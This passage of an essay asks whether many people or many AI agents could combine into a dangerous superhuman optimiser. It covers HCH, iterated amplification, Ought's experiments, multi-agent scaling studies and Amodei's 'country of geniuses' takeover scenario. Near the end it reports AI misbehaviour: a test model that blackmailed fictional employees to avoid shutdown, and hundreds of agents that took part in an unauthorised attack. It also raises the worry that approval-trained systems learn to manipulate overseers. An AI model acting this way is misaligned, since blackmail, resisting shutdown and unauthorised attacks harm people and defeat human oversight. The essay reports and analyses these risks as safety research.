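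Training is much slower because it requires far more arithmetic. If training such a model takes an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and a multiply-and-add counts as two operations, the population would need 1.25 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 400 million years. More people would help, but not enough. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 600,000 times as many as all eight billion people combined. In practice, people could only run a model that computers had already trained, with whatever goals that training had produced.

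### Correcting mistakes

These figures assume that people make no arithmetic mistakes. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would be given away by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". Even at an error rate of one step in a thousand, which is optimistic for tired people, calculating each token would involve about 49 million mistakes.

Many of these errors would be harmless. Companies routinely round a model's parameters to save memory, and the model still works, so it can probably tolerate a wrong final digit. A lost minus sign or misplaced decimal point is more serious, and its effects can spread through every later layer. Researchers who deliberately corrupt the numbers inside neural networks, including language models, find that a few badly placed errors can ruin a model, while many others have little effect.

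The remedy is to give each step to several people and use the most common answer. With nine people, the group's answer can be wrong only if at least five of them are. There are 126 ways to choose five people from nine, so if mistakes are independent and each person is wrong with probability p, the chance of failure is about

126 × p⁵

When p is one in a thousand, this comes to about 1.3 in ten trillion, or one failure in every 160 tokens. If p is one in a hundred, 17 people per step would do at least as well. Redundancy therefore takes surprisingly few people per step. But one person can't compare the answers alone, because that person's mistakes would get through. Instead, each of the nine people doing the next step should receive all nine answers and compare them independently. If the comparison takes another ten seconds, the latency doubles and the total work rises 18-fold.

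| Task | No checking | Nine people on every step |
|---|---|---|
| One token, with many conversations at once | 61 seconds | 18 minutes |
| One token in a single conversation | 20 hours | 40 hours |
| An answer of 500 tokens | 14 months | 27 months |
| Training | 400 million years | 7 billion years |

John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a similar method can make a machine with unreliable parts as reliable as one likes, so long as the parts aren't too unreliable and fail independently. Human mistakes often aren't independent. If the instructions are ambiguous, all nine people may misread them in the same way. People can also leave, as the student in Dneprov's story did, or agree among themselves to give false answers.

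### How much speed matters

Suppose that an AI system would take control of the world if it ran on computers. If people calculated the same program by hand and carried out its instructions, each instruction would be just as harmful. The substrate matters because it determines whether the computation can happen in time to have an effect. Rivals who had 14 months to respond to each page of a plan would have little to fear from it, and the plan would be out of date before anyone had finished calculating it.

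During the First World War, the British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson spent about six weeks calculating by hand how the weather over part of Europe had changed in six hours. In a book published in 1922, he imagined a hall where 64,000 people would calculate fast enough to keep up with the world's weather. A slower group could do the same calculations, but its forecasts would arrive after the weather they were meant to predict.

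Block considered the objection that his nation of China would be too slow to hold a conversation or play bridge. He replied that speed shouldn't matter, since we might meet intelligent beings so slow that we could follow their conversations only with time-lapse photography. This is a reasonable answer about whether a system has a mind, but it doesn't apply to whether the system is dangerous, because the harm it can do to other people depends on what they can do in the meantime.

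Some philosophers would treat speed as relevant from the start. Daniel Dennett argued in his essay *Fast Thinking* that a system isn't intelligent in any practical sense if it can't work out what matters in its surroundings quickly enough to look after itself. The Churchlands made a related point about light, which consists of electromagnetic waves. A man who waves a magnet in a dark room produces such waves, but the room stays dark because he would have to wave the magnet hundreds of trillions of times a second to produce visible light. It would be a mistake to conclude that light has nothing to do with electromagnetism. Similarly, a very slow version of a process may be a poor guide to what the process does at full speed.

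On this view, an argument that leaves out speed and the resources used doesn't yet show that AI is dangerous. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power leaves out both. A slow process can be very powerful if nothing opposes it, as natural selection was for billions of years. But the case for AI risk is about AI taking control from people who would resist, so "far more powerful" has to mean more powerful within the time those people need to respond.

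The general argument survives this correction, but it must now include speed as a condition for danger. It still doesn't depend on silicon, since a computer as slow as Richardson's hall would be just as harmless. People doing arithmetic by hand are far too slow to meet the condition.

The failure of this method is only weak evidence about other ways of organising people, because it wastes almost everything they can do. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the human brain, though he stressed the uncertainty. By that estimate, a person who does one multiply-and-add every ten seconds contributes less than a trillionth of what their brain could. A method that let people use their own judgement, even on tiny parts of a problem, would start with an enormous advantage.

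## Dividing a hard question among many people

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way of combining people that uses their judgement, whereas people who run a neural network by hand contribute only arithmetic. Each person receives a small question, spends a short time on it and can pass parts of it to others. Researchers call this factored cognition when each person sees little of the whole problem. It is the most deliberate attempt so far to design a superhuman reasoner made of people, and a few experiments have tested small versions of it.

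### Humans consulting HCH

In 2016 Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer that Hugh would give if he could consult the machine himself. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano named this HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he called it the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment".

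Real people can form only a finite version. Suppose that everyone works for half an hour in total and asks ten sub-questions, and that there are nine levels of helpers below the first person. The number of people is then

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁹ ≈ 1.1 billion

Together they do about 63,000 years of thinking. If everyone can ask all ten questions at once, the final answer arrives within five hours, because each of the ten levels adds at most half an hour. If every question depends on the answer to the one before, only one person can work at a time and the answer takes 63,000 years, so HCH is still subject to the limits on serial tasks.

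For example, a town council might want to know whether repairing or replacing its old bridge would be cheaper over the next 30 years. The first person has an engineer's notes on the bridge and two levels of helpers, and passes on only the figures that each helper needs.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is it cheaper to repair the bridge or replace it? | Replace it, which saves £150,000 |
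| 1 | What would the old bridge cost over 30 years? | £1.5 million |
| 2 | What does it cost to paint 2,000 square metres six times at £50 a square metre? | £600,000 |
| 2 | What do 300 steel beams cost at £3,000 each? | £900,000 |
| 1 | What would a new bridge cost over 30 years? | £1.35 million |
| 2 | What does it cost to build 40 metres at £30,000 a metre? | £1.2 million |
| 2 | What do 30 inspections cost at £5,000 each? | £150,000 |

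The helpers at level 2 don't need to know that the questions are about a bridge. Each helper at level 1 adds two numbers, and the first person compares the totals.

A small mistake can change the result. If building really costs £35,000 a metre, the new bridge comes to £1.55 million and the council should repair the old one. But the first person sees only a total and can't tell it is wrong. The work may also leave out something important that no one asked about, such as the shops that would go bankrupt while the road was closed. A stronger version of HCH reduces this risk by letting people return to the same helper with further questions and put helpers in touch with one another.

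### Iterated amplification

Christiano wanted to use this idea to train AI. A program can learn to play Go from whether it wins, and to label pictures from labels that people supply. *Supervising strong learners* (2018), the main paper on his method, is about tasks such as making economic policy, for which neither signal is available because nobody can reliably demonstrate the right answer or recognise it.

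The method, iterated amplification, builds up to such tasks in stages:

1. Developers train a simple AI assistant to do what a person would do in a short time.
2. A person receives many copies of the assistant and uses them to answer harder questions. This is amplification.
3. The developers train a new assistant to give the team's answers quickly and on its own. This is distillation.
4. The person receives copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats.

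Each round adds roughly one level to the tree. After nine rounds, a single assistant should approximate the answers of the 1.1 billion people, without anyone having to assemble those people. The time limit exists because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

This can produce a safe and powerful system only if people with little time and context can together be far more capable than any one of them, and if the system still reflects their good intentions. These requirements closely match the two questions about collective optimisers, whether people can form one and whether it would be dangerous.

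### Good people in a dangerous whole

Yudkowsky doubted that the method could meet either requirement. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains his objections and Christiano's replies.

When Yudkowsky asked what a large system of this kind would look like, Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass on one another's phone numbers, while nobody understands the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after Searle's room. Good people who operate the parts of a computer by hand can't make the system good, even if they are free to break the rules on grounds of conscience, because they don't know what it is calculating or how anyone will use the result. Similarly, the man in Searle's room can't use his Chinese replies to order the food he likes.

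Yudkowsky is right that a whole can lack a property that all its parts have. In List and Pettit's example, a board of directors contradicts itself even though every director is consistent. A group can also lack the good intentions that all its members have if no member understands enough of a decision to object to it.

Christiano agreed, and said that his case for safety had never relied on good parts making a good whole. In his view, misalignment comes from specific optimisation pressures. For example, trainers who reward answers for sounding convincing create pressure to persuade at the expense of truth. His plan was to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them without introducing any, and repeat. He accepted that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful optimisation together, and that this would put the plan "back to square one".

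Yudkowsky expected that a system trained to win the approval of people with little time and understanding would learn to manipulate them. Someone in the discussion, apparently Christiano, replied that a group that can't reproduce a flash of creative insight could instead search through a vast number of candidate answers, but that the search might find one that exploits a weakness in the people judging it. A commenter under *Humans Consulting HCH* suggested that an answer could brainwash whoever reads it into giving the same answer to the next person.

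Yudkowsky was most interested in imitating people exactly, since an exact imitation of a good person would have no hidden harmful purpose. But he argued that exact imitation is harder than surpassing people. A Go program that could beat a particular master, for example, would be easier to build than one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. An AI capable of exact imitation might already be dangerously powerful. Christiano did not expect perfect imitation, but hoped that a smarter overseer with access to the assistant's internal workings could detect harmful side effects. He said this was a hard problem he had not solved.

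One reader of the exchange offered companies as a milder case. Companies produce things no employee could produce alone, and they misbehave only moderately because executives have a fair idea of the whole picture. This protection would weaken as an organisation's work exceeded what its executives could understand. The exchange therefore favours the general argument on the question of danger. Christiano showed that a collective of decent people need not be harmful, but neither he nor Yudkowsky thought the members' decency would be enough to make it safe.

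### The one-day mathematicians

To test the claim about capability, Yudkowsky named a task that he thought such a system could not do. Each agent works for a single day, starts it knowing only arithmetic, and is bright enough to learn algebra by the evening. The agents must invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way to train neural networks that takes account of how the slope of the error changes without writing out the Hessian, the full table of those changes. For a network with a million parameters, the table would have a trillion entries. Martens (2010), in *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization*, used the method to train deep networks without pre-training, a preliminary training stage, and got better results than earlier researchers.

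Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday comparison explains it well enough for someone to design anything with it. A second derivative alone is easier to explain because it can be compared to acceleration. The agents could follow a program that invents the method, but each would then be like a dog trained to operate a computer, and their understanding and good intentions would not affect the result.

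Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for an unlimited time, but he believed that people who each had only a short time would eventually reach good enough answers. He thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far people can break intellectual work into smaller parts, and he wanted to find simple tasks on which they expected different results and run the experiments.

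The discussion under *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* made the disagreement more precise. A commenter who doubted Christiano's plan thought that 100,000 scientists, working one after another for a week each, could probably match one scientist working for a year. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each would have about 40,000 times as many working hours as one scientist with a week, but he did not think they could match that scientist unless they became "human transistors".

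The reason is the time it takes to catch up. If a newcomer has time T and needs time c to learn what others have found, the share left for new work is

1 − c ÷ T

A scientist who spends two days of a five-day week catching up still has three days to work, but someone who has only ten minutes and needs all ten to read the notes has no time left. The reply to this was that no one has to learn everything, because one person could track one condition that a theory must satisfy while someone else tracks another. The reply included the concession that this does not work for skills that exist only because one person has practised for a long time. The group would have to rebuild those skills from scratch.

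People also tend to discover the right question by working on the wrong one. Suppose each answer increases a person's understanding by a fraction c of what they already understand, so that t answers multiply it by (1 + c)^t. Someone with time for only 30 answers that each add 10% multiplies their understanding by about 17, while someone who spends years on 10,000 questions that each add 0.1% multiplies it by about 22,000. Adding levels to the tree helps only if it makes each of the 30 answers add more understanding. It may well do so up to a point, but nobody has measured how far.

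### Steps that nobody needs to understand

In one sense, a theorem shows that intellectual work can be divided into small parts. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that any problem a computer can solve splits recursively into sub-problems that each need very little working memory. The paper is about language models that call copies of themselves, but the argument would also apply to people who follow instructions.

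One of the two proofs breaks up the work of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a long strip of squares. Each step changes very little, so to find out what is in square 40 after step 1,000, it is enough to know what was in squares 39, 40 and 41 after step 999, and whether the machine was at one of them. Each of those questions splits in the same way, back to the start of the calculation. A helper needs to see only the original problem and a little extra information, mainly the square number and the step number. Even for a calculation of a trillion steps, the step number takes only about 40 binary digits. However, the tree of questions can be extremely deep, and unless somebody stores the answers, helpers will work out the same ones repeatedly.

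In principle, people who each see almost nothing could invent Hessian-free optimisation if a computer program could. But they would do it in the way Yudkowsky had ruled out, since a helper who knows what is in square 39 learns nothing about neural networks from it. The theorem doesn't settle whether hard problems also split into steps that people can understand and judge. Christiano's plan depends on their splitting this way, and so does the hope of avoiding the enormous amount of work needed to run a computer by hand.

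### Ten minutes each

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied this question with human participants. Ben Goldhaber led the first experiment, with Ought's help, between September and November 2018. Programmers worked in relay on problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and a computer program. One easy problem is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed a page of notes and some code to somebody who had seen none of the work.

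In the relay, 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The relay therefore looks much less efficient, but this wasn't a controlled comparison. Fifteen of the 40 problems had five players or fewer, and most players had little practice at this way of working.

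The longest chain had 41 players. It probably failed because of a mistake in a single line of code, which later players could not find in ten minutes. On another problem, the final answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending his whole turn reading. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players used their turn just to tidy the notes for the next person.

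The Equational Theories Project, by contrast, could combine the work of strangers because a computer checked every proof. Project Euler's website confirms only the final answer, so a mistake in an intermediate step could go unnoticed. The relay was also a poor imitation of HCH, because the players worked one after another and each saw the whole problem.

### Judging arguments one step at a time

A later experiment came closer to the tree that Christiano had described. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, published by Ought in January 2020, William Saunders and colleagues tested whether people who had not read a text could judge a claim about it by checking small parts of an argument.

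An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim that was at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then supported the claim, whether or not it was true, with sub-claims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Each participant saw one step of the argument and estimated how likely its conclusion was to be true. At least four people rated each step, and the claim passed only if every step did.

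The experiment compared three depths of tree. At depth 0, participants saw the claim alone. At depth 1 they also saw quotations, and at depth 2 they judged sub-claims as well. The trees averaged 4.2 steps each, and 49 of the 51 had enough ratings for the full analysis.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
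| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The score at depth 0 is no better than chance, since rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. When participants guessed from the claim alone, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. Showing people pieces of an argument therefore seems to have helped. But Ought chose the rules for combining the ratings separately for each depth, after seeing the data. Two other rules gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. With the second layer of the tree, only one more true claim was accepted and one more false claim rejected, and some participants at depth 2 also saw more text than those at depth 1.

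With one of those other rules, false claims passed nine times. In eight of these cases, participants had not noticed that essential evidence was missing. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The review called the characters "kids" and "brats", which suggests teenagers, but the critic meant that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was spread through the review, so no short quotation could correct the mistake. True claims failed twelve times under the same rule. Mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed to eight of these failures, and in six the evidence was too indirect for a small tree, as when two paragraphs make it clear that a critic admires a film but no single sentence says so.

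Errors also accumulate over a chain of steps. If participants judge each step correctly 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will get all the steps right 66% of the time in a chain of four, but almost never in a chain of a hundred. With 99.9% accuracy on each step, they would get all hundred right 90% of the time. Repeating each step and taking the most common answer works for arithmetic, but it would help less with film reviews, because participants disagreed widely and tended to believe claims whether or not they were true.

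The reviews were about 5,000 characters long, so anyone could have read one in a few minutes and probably judged the claim better than the group did. The experiment was meant to test a method on a small scale and could not have shown superhuman ability.

### From people to language models

Ought ended these experiments at the end of 2019 and began building Elicit, an AI research assistant. It continued to apply factored cognition to software, and its *Updates* include a library and tutorial for using the method with language models. Elicit became a separate company in September 2023. According to Ought (2023), the new company bought Ought's intellectual property and took over most of its staff. Christiano was one of the three board members who approved the sale.

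Language models suit such experiments well, since a researcher can run thousands of copies without recruiting anyone. In an early test, EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with several layers of brackets. The model either answered directly or worked through the problem one step at a time.

| Layers | Direct answer correct | Step-by-step answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
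| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Working in steps helped a great deal, but accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew, because one mistake often spoiled the final answer. When each problem branched into several separate calculations, accuracy fell even faster, from 22% at the first level to under 1% at the third. On a set of harder word problems, the model scored about 22%, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing. Those problems required it to work out which calculation to do, and EleutherAI suspected that the worked examples left out the difficult steps.

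Later systems are closer to HCH, with a program in Hugh's place. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a model that calls itself on parts of a very long text, because models perform worse as their input gets longer. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the copy that solves a sub-problem returns only its answer, so its working does not take up memory in the copy that called it. Yang and colleagues found that recursion improved accuracy on long logic problems and four-by-four Go.

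The size of the gain depends on the task. *Complexity Agnostic Recursive Decomposition of Thoughts* (2026) reports improvements of 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points for small models on mathematics problems, although the models also produced less text. For agents that use software tools in long tasks, *TaReD* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates up to 40 points higher than those of the methods it was compared with.

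These results show that decomposition can make a system more capable than one copy of the same model. They are weaker evidence about people, because much of the benefit comes from overcoming a model's limited memory for text. The ants in Dreyer's maze gained from working together for a similar reason. A person with a notebook and a few months already has a good way to keep track of a long problem.

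### What a success would have shown

One ambitious target researchers discussed was for a group to solve the hardest exercise in a textbook, using participants who had not read the book and had perhaps half an hour each. No participant could have solved it alone in that time. If the participants also couldn't have recognised the right solution, a group that solved the exercise would have passed one of the hardest tests of a collective optimiser.

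But a student could read the book and solve the exercise in a few months. A group that did equally well would show that many people working briefly can replace one person working for months. To show that people can form a far more powerful optimiser than one person, the results would have to keep improving as the tree grew, until the group was solving problems that no mathematician could solve in a lifetime.

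A failure on a small scale is weak evidence, because almost everyone would expect it. Suppose a group of a hundred people has a 5% chance of solving the exercise if people can form a far more powerful optimiser, and a 1% chance if they can't. Someone who thinks there is a 5% probability that people can form one would raise it to about 21% after a success, but lower it only to 4.8% after a failure. These numbers are illustrative, but the actual experiments were very small. A scientist's working year of 2,000 hours contains 12,000 ten-minute turns. The relay players had 288 turns in total, spread over 40 problems, and the film-review trees contained about four steps each.

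The lack of later demonstrations is somewhat stronger evidence. In the 2018 discussion, someone who was evidently Christiano predicted that people with moderate training could learn to break up tasks like Yudkowsky's, and that good demonstrations would probably follow within one or two years. Two years later a reader asked whether they had appeared, and he replied that they had not and that progress had been much slower than he had hoped. This is evidence that people find it hard to break difficult thinking into small steps that they still understand. It is weaker evidence that they can't, because Ought had stopped its experiments by then, and no one had tried a tree with thousands of trained people.

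## Organisations made of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. A company can get thousands of agents just by starting more copies of a program, whereas it would have to recruit and pay thousands of trained people to work through a tree of questions. A group of agents can have managers, departments and shared records like a firm, but its members think fast and can be copied. This makes it easier to separate the effects of organisation from the contributions of the members.

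### A country of geniuses

The best-known description of such a group is the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is how Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, summed up the AI he expected in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). Each genius would be a copy of one model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks, and thinks at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies, which could work separately or collaborate as people do.

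In the 2026 essay, which is about the dangers, Amodei imagines that a country of 50 million geniuses appears somewhere in the world around 2027, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about. The country might conquer others, help terrorists, or make a dictator unbeatable. Even if it were peaceful, it might put huge numbers of people out of work or change the world too quickly for anyone to adapt. Amodei thinks the country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

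Much of this would also be true of a real country of such people.

| Part of the warning | Would it apply to 50 million human geniuses? |
|---|---|
| Better weapons, strategy and diplomacy | Yes |
| Expert help for terrorists or dictators | Yes |
| Severe disruption of other economies | Yes |
| Ten thoughts for every one of ours | No, brains can't run faster |
| A population that grows as fast as chips arrive | No, people take two decades to raise and train |
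| Motives outside the human range | No |
| The same hidden fault in almost every member | No, people vary |

Amodei compares the threat from a country of 50 million AI geniuses with Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, which were dangerous although they consisted of ordinary people. But a country of 50 million average people would be about the size of South Korea, and nobody would expect it to take over the world. Amodei assumes nothing special about how the geniuses organise themselves, so their ability is what makes their country so much more alarming.

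At ten times human speed, the geniuses would finish a year of serial thinking in about five weeks, which a larger population thinking at human speed couldn't do.

A forum post, *Dario Amodei’s “Machines of Loving Grace” sound incredibly dangerous, for Humans*, instead puts human experts in place of AIs inside the datacentre, in a world run by less intelligent beings. It asks whether the experts could take control, perhaps by operating robots. Their motives are human, so any danger comes from their ability and their situation. The post also mentions that the owners might delete the experts before they could do anything.

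Physical processes limit how much even geniuses can speed up research. In the 2024 essay, Amodei guesses that powerful AI could speed up biology tenfold, so that 50 to 100 years of progress would take 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells take time to grow and researchers have to repeat experiments. If a tenth of the work can't be sped up, Amdahl's law limits the overall speedup to tenfold, however clever or numerous the workers are.

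Amodei expects as much as a tenfold gain because he thinks a few discoveries, roughly one a year, account for more than half of progress in biology. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often several each, so he infers that skill matters more than luck. Repeated success could also come from the money and talented students that a first success attracts. Still, his view fits the history of prime gaps, where two individuals found the decisive ideas and a well-organised group improved on them.

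### Teams with the same budget as one agent

Researchers at Google and MIT have measured what organisation adds when the members are identical. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers a program joins together without checking them;
- a manager who divides the work and checks the results;
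- equals who debate with one another;
- a hybrid, with a manager and some discussion between workers.

The experiments covered nine models and six sets of tasks, 260 combinations in all. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and limit on total computation. Most of the teams consisted of copies of one model, so no member was better than the others, and the comparison is a clean test of the best-member standard.

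| Tasks | Completed by a single agent | Completed by a team with a manager |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% |
| Typed computer commands | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

Financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent can read a company's filings while a second follows the news about its regulators and a third studies its operations. Making an object in Minecraft takes steps that must be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks in place and crafts the wall. A managed team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. The team used up its budget on messages. No team design helped with the Minecraft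 tasks, and the best, the hybrid, completed only 34.6% of them.

Averaged over all the tasks and designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents when the total amount of thinking stayed the same, though they did much better on one kind of work. Checking also mattered, since independent agents, which never saw one another's mistakes, had the lowest success rate of any design.

The capability of the models had a clearer effect, with more capable models doing better in every design. The number of agents had no clear effect of its own. In teams with a manager, strong workers under a weak manager did better than weak workers under a strong one. Kim and colleagues also found that teams rarely helped once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. This suggests that organisation will matter less for any given task as models improve, although there will always be harder tasks that even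 a much better model usually fails.

Talking is expensive for agents as well as for people. For a team of n agents, the total number of turns, in which an agent reasons and responds, followed this curve:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

For larger teams, doubling the size roughly triples the number of turns. The curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with the 7 that a single agent needed. Software's bandwidth advantage is currently smaller than it looks, because an agent uses up part of its budget reading each file it receives. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually share their internal calculations directly instead of writing to one another, which could change the result.

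In a smaller test with up to nine agents, one model did best in teams of seven. With a more capable model, debating teams did best at a smaller size. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had around eight members, though this does not measure the quality of the applications. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares such patterns to the way firms first gain from growing and later lose from it.

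Because the budget was fixed, the study by Kim and colleagues is a good test of organisation but a poor guide to how powerful a large group could become. A company that adds agents can give each one its own budget, just as a firm that hires people gets more hours of work. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and on two of the six task sets each combination was tested on only 20 tasks.

### A million steps without a mistake

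The most striking success of a group of agents is on a serial task, the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a group of agents solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Language models working alone rarely managed more than a few hundred moves.

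Meyerson and colleagues used separate agents for each move. Like a helper in HCH, each agent saw very little: the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. It answered with one move and the resulting position. Several agents answered the same question, and the system accepted an answer once it had k more votes than any other.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p, and that all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap the right votes with the wrong ones. In the swapped sequence the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes, so the first sequence is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

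1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If one vote in a thousand is wrong, the results for the 20-disk puzzle are as follows.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of solving the whole puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1, the first answer wins | 1 in 1,000 | Practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

A puzzle with a billion steps would need a lead of only four votes. The votes on a step can happen at the same time, so they add little delay. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three and GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and the system made no mistakes.

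The arithmetic holds only if mistakes are mostly independent. When the researchers tested the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But some steps in the full run were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because they tended to come from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong.

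This is better evidence than the crowds playing chess that a group can do well on serial work. But the group became more reliable, not faster, because the million steps still had to happen one after another.

The puzzle is also a limited test because people already know how to solve it. The instructions contained the strategy, and a short computer program could have produced every move almost instantly. Meyerson and colleagues chose the puzzle for this reason, since they wanted to test whether agents can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. Each position contains everything an agent needs to choose the next move, and any two agents who choose correctly will give the same answer, so their votes can be counted. Simply counting votes would not work for planning a war or running a business, because two good plans would hardly ever match.

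Voting also makes results worse when most voters are wrong, as it did for the silent groups in Dreyer's maze. An agent that sees only the current position can't tell that an earlier step went wrong. *LEAD* (2026), which tests methods that choose one move at a time on this puzzle and another, treats the inability to recover from mistakes as a bottleneck.

Meyerson and colleagues hope that the method will solve problems on the scale of whole organisations and societies. It might suit the parts of those problems that already have exact procedures, such as processing tax returns. The result doesn't yet show that a group of agents can find a procedure that none of them knew.

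### What changes when the members are software

Groups of agents have many of the same strengths and weaknesses as groups of people.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best size in small experiments | Three were as good as five at code-breaking | Often seven or eight, sometimes fewer |
| Cost of communication | Possible links grow with the square of the group's size | Turns grow almost as steeply |
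| Voting | Helps if most voters are right and their errors are independent | The same |
| Adding a member | Recruit and train somebody | Start another copy |
| Improving the members | Years of education | Replace every copy with a newer model |

The first three rows suggest that many of the limits on groups come from dividing up work and combining the results, whether the workers are humans or AI agents. In the last two rows, agents have a large advantage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research from its code and data. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. No firm could improve its entire human staff that quickly, so an organisation of agents can become far more capable even if it is no better organised.

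Real groups of agents are already much larger than the ones in these experiments. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 30,000 agents, as many as the staff of a large company, were running at once on one of its internal platforms, and that people still supervised the work. But 30,000 agents on separate jobs can get a lot of work done without being a single organisation with a plan, and the figure is not evidence that they can solve a problem together that none could solve alone.

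The effect of AI agents on output is easier to estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, points out that this doesn't mean eight times as much research. He estimates that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic can produce, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. The two figures can differ so much because speeding up one part of a job doesn't speed up the rest, a limit described by Amdahl's law. If coding took 60% of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

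According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the bottleneck at Anthropic is now the people who review the code. A company could speed up the work by letting agents review the code too, but it would lose one of the few points at which a person can notice a problem and object. If firms everywhere did the same, people would also lose the influence they have because firms need their work.

### When every member has the same fault

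Voting removes random mistakes but not a goal that all the voters share. Suppose 1% of a large population is ruthless. If nine people chosen at random vote on a plan, the chance that at least five are ruthless is about 126 × 0.01⁵, or one in 80 million. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that training has made a model ruthless. Copies of the model are either all ruthless or all decent, so the chance of a ruthless majority is 1% however many copies vote.

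Amodei uses a similar argument against the hope that AI systems will keep one another in check, as people and countries sometimes do. Developers train their systems in similar ways, and most systems may eventually derive from a few models, so they could all go wrong in the same way. His company benefits if people believe its products will be extremely powerful, but this argument doesn't depend on his forecasts.

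Amodei worries about AI systems because training is so unpredictable, not because he thinks they will inevitably seek power. In his view, models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from, and the results of training have repeatedly contradicted neat theories about what it must produce. In one of Anthropic's experiments, for example, a model that was about to be shut down sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees responsible. Critics call such tests artificial and say they trap the model into behaving badly. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed.

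In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents took part in an unauthorised attack on an outside company while being tested. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and one of them called it "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

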